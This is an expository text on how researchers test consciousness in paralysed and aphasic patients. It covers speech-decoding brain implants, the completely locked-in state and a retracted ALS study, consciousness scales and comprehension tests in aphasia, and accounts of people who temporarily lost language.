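A brain-computer interface turns brain activity into an output such as a letter, a spoken word or a change in a tone. In the intensive-care tests of command-following, researchers analysed the recordings afterwards, so the patient never found out whether a response had been detected. With an interface, the patient sees or hears the result at once and can act on it.

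A patient who can control the output well enough can exchange messages with other people. This is much better evidence of consciousness than a single detected response, because there are more ways to check it. Researchers can ask questions with known answers, and spelled answers are much harder to get right by luck than yes/no ones. Someone picking letters at random would spell a particular five-letter word only about once in 12 million tries. The patient can also correct mistakes. If the computer offers "water" and the patient keeps rejecting words until it offers "warmer", the patient probably had a message in mind from the start. Patients can also raise subjects nobody asked about. If one complains of a crease in the sheet under her left shoulder, a nurse can check whether it is there.

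These odds apply only if the patient chooses the letters. In facilitated communication the helper chose them, and software can have a similar effect. Many decoders clean up a noisy signal with a language model, a program that estimates which words are likely to follow which, and it may produce plausible English even when the signal is only noise. Fluent output is therefore weak evidence of communication unless it matches something the patient meant.

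### Decoding speech after a brainstem stroke

Edward Chang's team in San Francisco has tested speech decoders in people paralysed by brainstem strokes. According to Physics World, the team first decoded text from the brain of a man who had had a stroke 15 years earlier. *A high-performance neuroprosthesis for speech decoding and avatar control* (Metzger, Littlejohn and colleagues, 2023) describes the team's later work with a woman who had lost her speech at 30, about 18 years earlier.

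Surgeons placed a thin sheet of 253 electrodes on the surface of her cortex, over the areas that control the face, mouth and throat. She silently tried to say sentences shown on a screen, and software converted her brain activity into speech sounds and then into words from a vocabulary of 1,024. The median speed was 78 words a minute, compared with about 14 on her usual device, which she controlled with head movements. The median word error rate was 25%. This is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct sentence. The researchers could calculate it because they knew which sentence she was trying to say.

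In 2025 Kaylo Littlejohn and colleagues described a faster system for the same woman. The earlier one took about eight seconds to produce a sentence. Ellery, writing for the University of California, calls this lag a long-standing challenge for these devices. The new system decoded her brain activity in steps of 80 milliseconds and began producing speech while she was still attempting the sentence. It produced about 47 words a minute with the full vocabulary, in a synthetic voice based on recordings from before her stroke. This approach probably reduces accuracy somewhat, because the software can't use later words to help identify earlier ones.

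Researchers trained the brain implant system on a woman's silent attempts to speak, although ScienceAlert's *Woman's brain implant turns her thoughts into speech in real time* gives the impression that she only had to think the sentences. One of the researchers, Cheol Jun Cho, told Refractor that they decode the stage "after we've decided what to say" and how to move the vocal tract.

Her cortex therefore still produced distinct activity for different speech sounds after 18 years without intelligible speech. Metzger and colleagues also found that some electrodes responded mainly to attempted movements of particular parts of the mouth, such as the lips or tongue, as in people who can speak. She is unlikely to have developed this arrangement in less than two weeks of training. The result fits the earlier studies of inner speech in anarthria. However, she could still make a few simple sounds,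 so she had not completely stopped using her speech system.

### Decoding words that nobody tries to say

Trying to speak is tiring for people with severe paralysis. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025), Kunz, Krasa and colleagues tested whether a decoder could work when people only imagined speaking. Their four participants had small arrays of electrodes in the motor cortex. One was a 52-year-old woman who had had a stroke in the pons about 19 years before joining the trial and could speak only slowly and indistinctly. The other three had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. One of them, a 33-year-old man, needed a ventilator and could move only his eyes.

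The team first compared brain activity for seven short words. When participants imagined saying a word, the pattern resembled the one for trying to say it, but was weaker. Another component of the activity showed whether they were trying to speak or only imagining it. This was true even of the man who could move only his eyes, whose attempts to speak would have looked the same to an observer as his inner speech.

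Three participants then used a decoder that turned imagined sentences into text in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the error rates were 14% and 24% for two people with ALS and 33% for the woman with the stroke. Two of the three also tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with error rates from 26% to 54%. At the upper end of that range, a listener would often miss the meaning of a sentence. All three still preferred imagining speech to attempting it, because it took less effort and made them look more natural.

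Kunz and colleagues also looked for inner speech that they had not asked for. Two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the decoder produced numbers that tended to rise as they counted. When participants were asked to think about something such as a favourite film quotation, the decoder produced more words than when they tried to clear their minds, but the sentences were mostly gibberish. The researchers declined to publish these sentences because they could not tell whether the output represented the participants' thoughts. That was sensible, since a language model might produce a few plausible phrases among nonsense from noise alone.

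Such a decoder would also be hard to use with an unresponsive patient because hearing a word produces a similar pattern to saying it. In the woman with the stroke, the team could identify which of the seven words she was hearing 92% of the time, compared with 80% for words she tried to say aloud. If a doctor asked an unresponsive patient "Do you want water?" and the decoder produced "water", the patient might only have heard the question. The answer would have to come after a silence and contain words that nobody had just spoken.

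Nobody doubted that these participants were conscious, since they could already communicate and had consented to surgery. The decoders are evidence about how much of the speech system survives paralysis. To learn whether someone who cannot move at all can be conscious, researchers must study patients whose consciousness is in question.

### The completely locked-in state

In ALS, the eye muscles are usually the last to fail. People who stay alive on a ventilator may eventually lose control of these too, a condition called the completely locked-in state. Because they can prepare for this loss, a brain-computer interface seems an obvious solution.

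In 2008 Andrea Kübler and Niels Birbaumer combined results from 35 severely paralysed patients, most of them with ALS, who had trained with a brain-computer interface. None of the seven in the completely locked-in state could communicate even "yes" or "no". Among the other 28, the degree of paralysis made no difference to how well they used the interface. Performance collapsed when the last movement disappeared, rather than declining gradually as paralysis got worse, which suggests that paralysis itself was not the obstacle.

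Kübler and Birbaumer suggested that goal-directed thinking might die out in these patients through extinction, the process by which a rat stops pressing a lever that no longer delivers food. A completely paralysed person may want thousands of times to have the light turned off or an itch scratched without being able to do anything about it, and might gradually stop forming intentions as a result. Animal experiments gave this idea some support. In the 1960s Neal Miller's laboratory reported that rats paralysed with curare could learn to change their heart rate for a reward, but later attempts to repeat this failed, which could mean that a completely paralysed animal cannot learn in this way.

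The hypothesis is difficult to test, because a patient who has stopped forming intentions will look the same as one who forms them but can't express them. Some locked-in stroke patients went unrecognised for years and responded soon after somebody asked the right question, so years of ignored wishes do not always destroy the ability to act on a goal. But those patients could usually still move their eyes, and being able to look up at the ceiling when they chose to might have been enough to preserve that ability. Even if the hypothesis is right about intentions, a person who no longer wanted to answer might still have experiences, such as hearing music or feeling pain.

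In 2017 Ujwal Chaudhary, Birbaumer and colleagues reported that they had communicated with four patients with ALS who were in the completely locked-in state or entering it. The patients heard statements with known answers, such as the name of a husband, and thought "yes" or "no" while near-infrared light measured blood oxygen in the cortex. A program then classified each recording as a "yes" or a "no", and the team reported that it was right about 70% of the time. That would be accurate enough for a crude conversation, because if each answer were independent, asking the same question nine times and taking the majority would give the right answer about 90% of the time. The team also asked the patients about their lives and reported that they said they were happy.

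Martin Spüler, a computer scientist, reanalysed the data and found no reliable difference between the "yes" and "no" recordings. In 2019 an investigation by the German Research Foundation concluded that Chaudhary and Birbaumer had committed scientific misconduct by filming the sessions only partially, not properly disclosing how they analysed the data, and making false statements. *PLOS Biology* retracted the paper that December. The two researchers rejected the findings and stood by their results. The retraction removes the evidence that the four patients could answer questions, and therefore the evidence that they were happy, but it does not show that they were unconscious.

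### One letter a minute

In 2022, Chaudhary, Birbaumer and colleagues published a study of a German man in his thirties with ALS. He had used an eye tracker until he could no longer control his eyes well enough. In 2019, surgeons put two arrays of 64 electrodes each into the parts of his cortex that plan and control movement, an operation he had agreed to while he could still signal.

The team asked him to imagine movements for nearly three months but could not get a usable signal. They then tried a simpler method, in which a computer measured how fast certain nerve cells were firing and played the result as a tone, with a higher pitch for faster firing. The man heard a target tone and had to raise or lower his own tone to match it, using whatever mental strategy he could find. He learned to do this within about two weeks.

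He used the same skill to spell. The computer read out groups of letters, and he raised the tone to accept a group or lowered it to reject it, then did the same for individual letters. He selected about one letter a minute, so a short sentence could take half an hour. He matched the practice tones at least 80% of the time on 107 of the study's 135 days. On 44 of those 107 days, or about a third of all 135, he produced text that others could understand.

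He asked for particular soups and an album by the band Tool, and told his young son that he loved him. He also commented on how the speller worked and suggested improvements. Random tones would not have spelled out a request for a named band, even though the researchers decided which output was intelligible and could pick the best 44 days and discard many days of failed spelling.

The result comes from only one patient, and the earlier misconduct finding makes it reasonable to want another team to repeat it. If the report is accurate, it is the best single piece of evidence that someone can have a rich mental life with no usable movement. The man composed messages while he was paralysed, so the evidence doesn't depend on memory, as it does when patients describe a period of paralysis afterwards.

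His success shows that goal-directed thinking does not always disappear as soon as movement does. It does not rule out that such thinking fades after long periods without any successful action, because he received the implant soon after he lost reliable eye control and had little time to stop trying. A better test would be a patient who learned to use the same kind of implant after years without any communication.

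### Why interfaces fail

The failures may come from weak signals rather than lost intentions, since the skull blurs the brain's electrical activity and a ventilator can add interference. The German patient needed electrodes inside his brain, and the first method failed even with those.

Patients may also be unable to see or hear the task. People who cannot move their eyes or blink may be unable to look at a screen, and their corneas can dry out. *Disorder of consciousness rather than complete Locked-In Syndrome*, a case series on end-stage ALS, describes an interface that uses hearing. A voice rapidly alternates between "yes" on one side and "no" on the other, and the patient answers by attending to one word, which strengthens the brain's response to it. In trials, 17 of 18 healthy volunteers did better than chance. Two of four patients with ALS had perfect accuracy, and the other two did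 no better than chance. None of the three patients locked in by a brainstem injury could control it.

Those last three patients were locked in, and so conscious by definition, but this device gave no sign of consciousness in any of them. A failure with it is therefore weak evidence that a patient is unconscious. The title of the case series suggests another explanation for failure, that people with end-stage ALS may have a disorder of consciousness instead of being locked in. That may be true of some of them, because ALS can damage parts of the brain outside the motor system, but a failure with this device is weak evidence for it.

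In *EEG-Based Framework for Reflexive and Perceptual Assessment in CLIS*, Leal, Bettencourt and colleagues (2025) blame problems with attention, working memory and alertness. Members of the team had spent ten months testing interfaces with one completely locked-in patient, whose performance was unpredictable and whose EEG varied greatly. They also found that how well the interface worked correlated with one measure of the patient's background EEG, which other researchers use to estimate arousal. A patient who drifts in and out of alertness could be fully conscious for an hour and unable to do the task for the rest of the day. The German patient's 44 good days out of 135 are compatible with this, though changes in the electrode signal could also be responsible.

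Leal and colleagues propose checking first whether a patient's brain responds to flashing lights and to changes in a sound. If it doesn't respond to one of these, no interface that relies on that sense can work, and the failure isn't evidence of what the patient wants. If the brain's responses to sound were normal, the signals were good and the patient was alert, but every interface still failed, it would be more plausible that goal-directed thought had faded.

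### Changing a tone in intensive care

Few people with a recent brain injury are good candidates for an implant. EEG is safer and already routine in intensive care, but results have been modest. Galiotta, Quattrociocchi and colleagues (2022), in *EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces for people with Disorders of Consciousness*, reviewed 27 studies and called the findings preliminary.

Claassen's team at Columbia University, which had earlier used EEG to look for covert responses to commands, reported a study in the journal *Brain* in October 2026. Healthcare in Europe's *BCI could help comatose patients communicate* (2026) describes the method. The team tested 41 clinically unresponsive patients a few days after they entered hospital. Each patient heard a beeping tone through headphones, and a recorded voice asked them to change its frequency by trying to open and close their hands. A bedside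 computer analysed the EEG and altered the tone in real time. The voice encouraged patients as they tried and congratulated them when the tone reached the target. "Frequency" could mean pitch or the rate of the beeps, but Lenz (2026), in *Jeder Dritte im scheinbaren Koma steuert einen Computer mit Gedanken*, describes patients making the beeps faster.

Thirteen of the 41 patients (32%) could control the tone after a short period of training. The meaning of this result depends on how often the tone would reach its target without any effort from the patient. If that happened in 5% of patients, about two of the 41 would succeed by luck, and the other 11 would need another explanation. If it happened in 20%, luck would account for about eight. Researchers could measure this rate by running the same program on recordings from patients who had no instruction, or they could ask patients to leave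 the tone alone in some trials and check whether it still moves.

Every patient in whom a separate test had detected cognitive motor dissociation could also control the tone. Even if there were only three such patients, the chance that all three would be among 13 randomly chosen successes is about 3%, so the tone results are unlikely to be pure noise. But both tests involve hand commands and EEG, so the same artefact, such as faint muscle tensing, could produce a positive result in both.

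Lenz also reports that patients who controlled the tone were considerably more likely to regain consciousness and independence. As in Claassen's earlier EEG study, better recovery doesn't show that the patients were conscious when they took the test.

The patients were all asked to do the same thing, so a tone that changed as instructed shows only that the patient may have followed the instruction. To communicate, a patient would need at least two signals and the freedom to choose between them. The researchers could ask a patient to raise the tone for "yes" and lower it for "no", begin with questions whose answers they could check, and only then ask about pain. Monti's patient did something similar in a scanner, and Aubinet and colleagues describe an EEG study in which patients answered by concentrating on the word "yes" or "no" on a screen.

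Families in the Columbia study suggested using a loved one's voice for the instructions and adding ways to detect pain and hunger. A familiar voice might hold a drowsy patient's attention longer, but it would not help a patient who could hear the words and no longer understood them.

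## When language itself is lost: evidence from aphasia

Locked-in patients usually keep their language, so they cannot show whether a person can have experiences without it. To test this, researchers need to study conscious people who have lost language, and people with severe aphasia come closest.

Someone who can't understand a question about their experience can't answer it. But most people with aphasia can move, at least on one side, so others can watch what they do. A man with global aphasia may look up when his wife comes in, push away food he dislikes, and lose his temper when nobody can work out what he wants. Neurologists take it for granted that he is conscious, as they would for anyone who behaved this way. The best reply to the objection that such behaviour might occur without experience comes from people who lost language for a while and could later say what it had been like.

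Aphasia takes several forms. In Broca's aphasia, speech is slow and broken, but understanding is often fairly good. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense, and they understand little of what they hear. People with anomic aphasia mainly have trouble finding words, and those with conduction aphasia mainly have trouble repeating them. Global aphasia is the most severe form and the most relevant here. The usual cause is a stroke in the left hemisphere, well away from the brainstem.

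### Conscious people who lose points on a consciousness scale

Schnakers, Bessou and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Aphasia on Consciousness Assessment*, gave the CRS-R to 24 people with aphasia after a stroke. None had been in a coma and all were fully conscious, so they should all have scored the maximum of 23. Eighteen did, but the other six, who were all among the 11 people with global aphasia, scored between 16 and 22.

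Three of the six could neither answer simple yes/no questions reliably nor show how to use everyday objects. Since either ability marks emergence from the minimally conscious state, a clinician who followed the diagnostic criteria would have diagnosed all three as minimally conscious.

Later papers have exaggerated this result. Aubinet and colleagues wrote in their 2025 review that half of the conscious patients with global aphasia were misdiagnosed as minimally conscious. Aubinet, Chatelle and colleagues (2021) wrote in *The Brief Evaluation of Receptive Aphasia test* that consciousness was underestimated in 54% of patients. But that figure counts the six of 11 patients who missed full marks, two of them by a single point. Three of the 11, or 27%, would have received the wrong diagnosis. With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 61%.

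Anyone using the scale properly would not have judged the three patients unconscious either. They all followed simple commands and looked at objects when the examiner named them, so they would have been rated minimally conscious "plus". Schnakers and colleagues explain that "close your eyes" is easier for a listener than "Am I clapping my hands right now?", which has more complicated grammar and requires a decision.

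Aphasia can also look like drowsiness. A patient loses a point for arousal by failing to respond to more than three spoken prompts during the session. All three patients lost this point, although they kept their eyes open throughout.

Some of the lost points may have been due to apraxia, an inability to carry out learned movements on purpose, which many people with aphasia also have. A person with apraxia may know what a comb is for but be unable to show it. Schnakers and colleagues reply that apraxia cannot be the whole explanation, because the three also failed the yes/no questions. Apraxia could still be a large part of the explanation, though, because it can also disrupt a nod.

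The paper also compares the three with the other eight people with global aphasia, and reports chi-squared values as high as 200. A two-by-two comparison of 11 people cannot produce a value above 11, so these figures must be wrong. The differences in communication and object use were guaranteed anyway, because the three were grouped together for failing both.

These results suggest that aphasia is more likely to lead to a wrong diagnosis in people paralysed by a brainstem stroke. Besides the three misclassified patients, two of the 11 failed the yes/no questions but were correctly diagnosed because they could use objects. A locked-in patient can't use objects, so the diagnosis depends on the questions. Had all 11 been paralysed except for their eyes, five would have counted as minimally conscious, which is close to the "half" in the later papers. Schnakers and colleagues suggest that a total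 score of 16 or 17 could alert clinicians to hidden aphasia. But one of the three misclassified patients scored 18, and a patient who can move only the eyes can score at most 14.

### The same problem in the brain recordings

A brain recording can show that a paralysed patient is responding to a spoken command, but a patient with aphasia may not understand the command. In *Impact of Aphasia on Brain Activation to Motor Commands*, Jacobson, Kansara and colleagues (2024) gave the EEG test for cognitive motor dissociation to intensive care patients with bleeding in the brain. All the patients were conscious and could either follow commands or copy movements. Fifty completed both the EEG test and a language assessment, and 36 of them had aphasia.

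The team report that brain activation was four times less likely in patients with impaired comprehension. More precisely, the odds of activation were about a quarter as high (an odds ratio of 0.23), which is a smaller difference than "four times less likely" suggests. If half of the patients with good comprehension had responded, 19% of those with impaired comprehension would have. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.89. But everyone in the study was conscious, so each missing response was a false negative. The patients in whom Bodien and colleagues detected no response to commands probably include some who were conscious but could not understand the request.

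Some patients in the minimally conscious state "minus" may be in the same position. Schnakers and colleagues cite scans by Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues in which "minus" patients had lower metabolism than "plus" patients in the left hemisphere, including the language areas. In the "minus" patients, Broca's area, which helps produce speech, was also disconnected from the rest of the language network. *Clinical subcategorization of minimally conscious state according to resting functional connectivity* (Aubinet and Larroque, 2018) reports no clear difference between the two groups in resting scans of the networks associated with awareness, or in the amount of grey matter. If these findings hold, a typical "minus" patient could be about as aware as a "plus" patient but have worse aphasia.

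Results from patients who improved complicate this. *Reappearance of Command-Following Is Associated With the Recovery of Language* describes three people who were "minus" when the Liège team first assessed them and followed commands 26 to 31 months later. Their language areas had recovered, but so had the thalamus or the precuneus, an area near the midline that researchers associate with self-awareness. The team concluded that "plus" and "minus" reflect different levels of consciousness as well as language ability.

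Three patients are too few to establish that, especially since the team chose them because they had improved. Many parts of an injured brain may recover together over two years, and the team didn't compare these patients with matched patients who stayed "minus". The "minus" group is probably mixed, with some patients who are as aware as "plus" patients but can't understand commands, and others who have less awareness as well as less language. Doctors can't use a group average to determine which kind of patient they are treating.

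### Two pictures and a word

Aubinet and colleagues designed the Brief Evaluation of Receptive Aphasia (BERA) to look for hidden comprehension problems in patients, who can take the test using only their eyes. The examiner shows two pictures, says a word or short sentence in French, and asks the patient to look at the matching one. Ten of the 30 items test whether the patient can tell sounds apart, as in *main* (hand) and *nain* (dwarf), ten test meaning, with pairs such as a bear and a reindeer, and ten test grammar, as in "she sleeps" and "they sleep". Half of the items in each set are easy because the two pictures have little in common.

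The pictures normally go side by side, but a locked-in patient who can't look sideways couldn't use that layout. Putting one picture above the other, as the team did for people who ignore one side of space, should suit locked-in patients too.

On a test of understanding scored out of 30, ten healthy volunteers answered every item correctly, and 52 conscious people with aphasia averaged 26. Someone guessing would average 15. One woman scored 15, although she was awake, had never been in a coma, and spoke fluently. Her result shows that a fully conscious person can score at chance on such a test.

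The team also tried the BERA on four people who had been in a coma after head injuries. One who had emerged from the minimally conscious state scored 22, and a "plus" patient scored 21. Someone guessing would score 21 or more only about 2% of the time, so both patients probably understood some of the words. The other two, one "plus" and one "minus", scored 16, and someone guessing would score at least that 43% of the time.

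A good score is therefore evidence of both language and awareness, but a score near chance has several possible causes. Aubinet and colleagues say they can't tell whether the "minus" patient had severe aphasia or other problems that kept him from doing the task, and they suspect both. They also interpret the separate scores for sounds, meaning and grammar, which seems premature for the two patients who scored 16, because each set has only ten items and someone guessing would get at least eight right about once in 18 attempts.

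The test works best when doctors already know that the patient is conscious. It can then show them which kinds of sentence to avoid. For other patients, the most suggestive result would be promptly looking at one of the two pictures every time but choosing at random. A patient who does this is attending to something and may not know what the words mean.

### Losing language for an afternoon

People who lose language temporarily can describe the experience afterwards. *Linguistic and Other Psychological Aspects of Paroxysmal Aphasia* (Lecours and Joanette, 1980) describes a monk, known as Brother John, whose epileptic seizures disrupted speech, understanding, reading and writing. Lecours and Joanette found no change in his consciousness during these spells and no effect on behaviour unrelated to language. A long spell began with the features of global aphasia, passed through those of Wernicke's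 and conduction aphasia, and ended with trouble finding words.

In *Origins of the Modern Mind* (1991), the psychologist Merlin Donald retells the best-known episode. Brother John was travelling by train to a town in Switzerland when a long spell began. He got off at the right place with his luggage and looked for a hotel. The first one turned him away, so he found another and handed over his passport so the clerk could fill in the forms. Later he felt hungry, went to a restaurant and pointed at a line on a menu he couldn't read. He got a dish he detested, ate it anyway, and went to bed. When he woke he could speak again, and went down to the desk to explain himself.

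Unlike people in seizures that impair awareness, Brother John changed his plan when the first hotel refused him, and he could describe the whole episode afterwards. He was evidently perceiving, feeling hungry and planning while he could neither speak nor understand language.

The details of that afternoon depend on his memory, but the aphasia itself is well documented because Lecours and Joanette studied his language during other spells. Unlike someone having a first stroke, he knew from many earlier spells that they passed. He also still knew what a menu was for, although he couldn't read it.

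Doctors can also switch off language deliberately for a few minutes. In the Wada test, usually done to prepare for epilepsy surgery, they inject a short-acting anaesthetic into the artery that supplies most of one hemisphere. The opposite arm goes limp, and if the drug has reached the hemisphere that handles language, the patient stops speaking and may not understand what anyone says. Many patients can later recognise objects that the examiner showed them while they had no language.

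Recognition alone is imperfect evidence of experience, since an object can seem familiar to someone who never consciously noticed it. A patient's description of being shown the object is much better evidence, but a patient who can't describe it may have experienced it too. In 1978 Gail Risse and Michael Gazzaniga put objects in patients' left hands while the left hemisphere was anaesthetised. Afterwards the patients could not say what they had held, but they could pick it out from a group of objects. A memory formed without language may be hard to put into words later, so "I don't remember anything" is weak evidence that the patient experienced nothing.

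In 1965 Serafetinides and colleagues reported that patients lost consciousness more often when the drug reached the hemisphere that handles language. That hemisphere may matter more for consciousness, or examiners may have mistaken a loss of language for unconsciousness, since a patient who can't understand a question won't answer it. The study of American veterans with head wounds raised the same difficulty.

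### What people say when words return

Written accounts of severe aphasia are rare. Lantéri-Laura points out in *Aphasia and Inner Language* that several conditions have to coincide for a patient to write one, starting with the patient's recovery. The people who write them have therefore recovered unusually well, and may have lost less language to begin with than those who never write one.

Edwin Alexander, who had trained as a philosopher, recalls in *Aphasia* that a stroke in 1980 took away his speech, reading and writing within seconds. He considered the question of how to recover language less important than "the continuance of concept", which seems to mean that he still had ideas after he lost the words.

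The brain scientist Jill Bolte Taylor had a haemorrhage in her left hemisphere in 1996. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) quotes her description of "the dramatic silence that had taken residency inside my head". She could no longer communicate or think in sequences of words, but "thinking in pictures was in". On the morning of the stroke, she couldn't read the phone number on a colleague's business card, so she called him for help by matching the shapes of the digits to the shapes on the keypad.

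Taylor's language was coming and going that morning, so she may have planned the call during a clearer spell. She also wrote her book years later, after regaining language, and describing a wordless experience in words may make it seem tidier than it was. But Alexander, Taylor and Brother John all describe being aware while their language was failing.

Most people with severe aphasia never recover enough to write about it, so others have to infer what they feel. *Language as a Threat* describes Mrs A, a retired mathematics professor, more than two years after a stroke. She understood almost nothing that people said to her, though she could repeat their words and sing familiar songs with the right lyrics. Unlike locked-in patients, who keep their language but can't speak, she could produce speech but had very little language left. She also had overwhelming anxiety about language. Researchers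 can't prove that a person who seems anxious feels anxious, but they have no more reason to doubt it in Mrs A than in anyone else who shows fear and can't explain it.

### Reasoning without sentences

Some people who have lost much of their language can still reason and do arithmetic. In 2000 Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal reported on a man with severe aphasia who had largely lost the use of grammar. He could still work out causes and effects and recognise that another person held a false belief. In 2005 Varley and colleagues described three men who could not reliably tell who did what to whom in sentences such as "the lion killed the man". Yet they could subtract correctly whichever number came first, and they could solve sums with brackets. Those sums have a structure much like that of the sentences they couldn't understand.

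Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson relied partly on cases of aphasia when they argued in *Nature* in 2024 that language is mainly a tool for communication rather than thought. They also drew on brain scans of healthy people, which show little activity in the language areas during arithmetic, logic puzzles and other demanding tasks that don't involve words.

Baldo and colleagues studied larger groups and reached a different conclusion. They compared 37 people who had aphasia after a left-hemisphere stroke with 23 who had a left-hemisphere stroke but no aphasia. In one test, participants arranged pictures to tell a story. The aphasic group earned 35% of the available points and the other group 61%. In another test, which involves less reasoning, participants spotted what was missing from a drawing. The scores were 49% and 69%, and that difference was not significant after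 the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and the size of the injury.

The contrast between the two tests is weaker than it looks. The gap was 26 points on the first and nearly 20 on the second, and the researchers did not report a statistical test of the difference between the gaps. Compared with age norms, more of the aphasic group were impaired at spotting missing parts (19%) than at ordering pictures (14%). If a problem with reasoning were the main cause, more of them should have been impaired at ordering pictures.

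Their second experiment is more persuasive. It used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the hidden-rule task that Schnakers's team gave to locked-in patients. Among 81 people with left-hemisphere strokes, those with aphasia found an average of 2.6 of the six rules, and those without it found 4.4. People with the worst comprehension did worst. All but one participant found at least one rule, so most had understood the task.

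Strokes damage more than language, though. The injuries in the aphasic group were more than three times as large on average. Baldo and colleagues adjusted for size, but injuries of the same size can differ in whether they reach neighbouring areas that matter for reasoning. Better evidence that language helps comes from healthy people, whose performance on such puzzles suffers much more when they repeat irrelevant syllables aloud than when they tap out a rhythm.

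Both sides can be right, because they are mostly answering different questions. Averages over dozens of people can show that language usually helps with reasoning. One man who reasons well with hardly any grammar shows that this kind of reasoning does not require it. Baldo and colleagues note that Varley's group found language was not critical for a task about locations, but also concluded that it probably helps. Nobody in this dispute thinks that the people who failed the card test were unconscious. They were looking at the cards, choosing between them and reacting to the feedback.

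### Inner speech and the sense of self

Finding a hotel, dreading a conversation and sorting cards don't obviously require people to think about themselves. Reflective self-awareness, the ability to notice and consider one's own thoughts and feelings, may depend more on words. The psychologist Alain Morin has argued that inner speech is central to it. On his account, silently saying "I'm jealous" turns a feeling into something a person can examine, much as a comment from someone else might.

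Gainotti (2021), in *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language...*, lists several philosophers with related views, including John Searle, who held that language shapes much of our consciousness. He also mentions the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal, who suggested that human consciousness may share some features with animal awareness but has a unique form because humans have language. These views are compatible with people having experience without language, and imply only that their experience would be different.

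In 2009 Morin used Taylor's stroke as a test case. Taylor wrote that the silence in her head affected her self-awareness and her sense of who she was (cited in Alexander, Hedrick and Stark, 2024, *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia*). If losing inner speech had this effect, that would support Morin's view.

Robert Mitchell replied the same year in a commentary titled "Self awareness without inner speech". Taylor's own account supports him. She noticed that her mind had gone quiet, realised that something was wrong with her, and decided to get help, which a person with no self-awareness could not have done. Morin can answer that she lost some kinds of self-awareness and not others, such as the ability to think about her past or her character. That is plausible, but her case can't establish it, because the bleeding affected more than language. She also lost her sense of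 where her body ended, which is hard to explain by a lack of inner speech.

A fair test would compare people who differ in inner speech but have otherwise similar injuries. Alexander and colleagues came closest. They asked 23 people with aphasia 30 times over three weeks whether they were experiencing inner speech, and measured how well each person recognised their own language problems. Participants reported inner speech in more than 78% of the samples, most often for remembering, planning or motivating themselves. The researchers found no significant link between the amount of inner speech and insight into the language problems.

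This counts only slightly against Morin. None of the participants had severe aphasia, and seven had language test scores in the range for latent aphasia or none. Recognising one's own speech errors is also only a small part of self-awareness. The 78% figure may be too high, since earlier studies of young adults found inner speech in about a quarter of samples. The young adults in those studies were asked to describe whatever was in their minds, whereas a direct question about inner speech could lead people to notice it or start it.

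Objective tests suggest much less inner speech. In *Inner speech deficits in people with aphasia*, Langland-Hassan, Faries and colleagues (2015) showed 11 people pairs of pictures, such as a box and some socks, and asked them to judge silently whether the names rhymed. The participants averaged 21.6 correct out of 40, little better than guessing, while healthy people averaged 36.4. Yet when the researchers read words aloud, the same participants judged the rhymes correctly almost nine times out of ten.

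The participants may have had little inner speech, or they may have been able to say one word silently but not hold two in mind and compare them. Inner speech may also be too sketchy for the test, so that a person could have a sense of silently saying "socks" without hearing the sounds clearly enough to match them with "box". Until researchers can tell who has no inner speech, they can't find out how losing it affects self-awareness. The people most likely to have lost it would also have the most trouble answering questions about themselves.

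### How much language was really gone

"Global" aphasia is seldom a total loss of language. Five of the people who took the BERA had this diagnosis, and they scored between 24 and 26 out of 30, close to the average for everyone with aphasia. Guessing would produce a score of 24 or more only about once in 1,400 attempts. The three people whom the CRS-R would have misclassified could follow simple commands. These patients show that people can have experiences without enough language to hold a conversation or answer a question about clapping. But they don't show what happens when all language is lost, and it would be hard to prove that an awake adult had ever lost it all.

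All these people had also used language since childhood. Brother John could find a bed for the night because he knew about hotels, passports and restaurants, and he must have learned much of this through words. Only a person who grew up without language could show whether experience depends on having learned one.

Baldo and colleagues describe a woman they call Chelsea, who was born with severe to profound hearing loss. It went untreated, and she had no language until she got hearing aids at 32. Her family communicated with her by pointing, gesturing and miming, and had not developed a system of signs. The family said she did household chores and helped look after her younger siblings. She later learned many words but hardly any grammar.

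On tests taken between the ages of 32 and 41, Chelsea scored in the average to high average range at copying patterns with blocks, assembling puzzles and spotting missing parts of drawings. But she consistently did badly at putting pictures in order to tell a story. On another test, she solved every item that involved completing a visual pattern, but only 20% of those that involved working out how several things were related. Her parents and two sisters scored normally. Baldo and colleagues take this as further evidence that language supports reasoning, though Chelsea had also had no schooling, while even her parents had completed at least six years.

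Chelsea was tested only after she had begun to learn words, so her scores don't directly show what her mind was like before. Her family's account of her doing chores and minding small children offers some evidence. If experience required language, she would have had none for 32 years, which is very hard to believe. But she grew up among people who talked and could exchange simple messages with them by gesture, so her case isn't evidence about life without communication.

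## Measures that need neither understanding nor action

A brainstem stroke can leave a patient unable to move, and damage to the left hemisphere can destroy the same patient's language. The patient might still hear a visitor's voice, feel a sore heel and dread the next injection, yet fail every test that requires responding to a request. A test for this patient must work without movement, answers or understanding of instructions. It should ideally also work without hearing or sight, because a blocked basilar artery can destroy both.

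The table lists the main brain tests, starting with the most demanding for the patient.

| Test | What the patient needs | What a positive result shows directly |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands during EEG or fMRI | Hearing, comprehension, memory and minutes of effort | The patient followed an instruction |
| Response to a wrong word | Hearing and knowledge of word meanings | The brain registered a clash of meaning |
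| Tracking of phrases | Hearing and probably some attention | The brain grouped syllables together |
| Response to speech sounds | Hearing | The brain distinguished one kind of sound from another |
| Resting metabolism or EEG | Nothing | The cortex is active in a way typical of conscious people |
| Perturbational complexity index | Nothing, but the cortex under the magnet must be able to respond | Areas of the cortex affect one another in complex ways |

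### Listening without a task

In a passive listening test, the patient hears speech and does not have to respond. If a sentence ends with a word that makes no sense, as in "she takes her coffee with milk and gravel", a healthy brain produces a larger negative wave, called the N400, about 400 milliseconds after that word. Aubinet and colleagues describe a study that detected it in 64% of patients with a recent disorder of consciousness. Patients who had an N400 were more likely to recover. Among patients who regained consciousness, aphasia was more common in those who had shown no N400, so a missing N400 may show only that the patient has lost language.

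An N400 doesn't prove that the patient experienced the sentence, either. In 1996 Steven Luck and colleagues showed words to healthy participants in such quick succession that the participants failed to report some of them. The unreported words still produced an N400 when they didn't fit the context.

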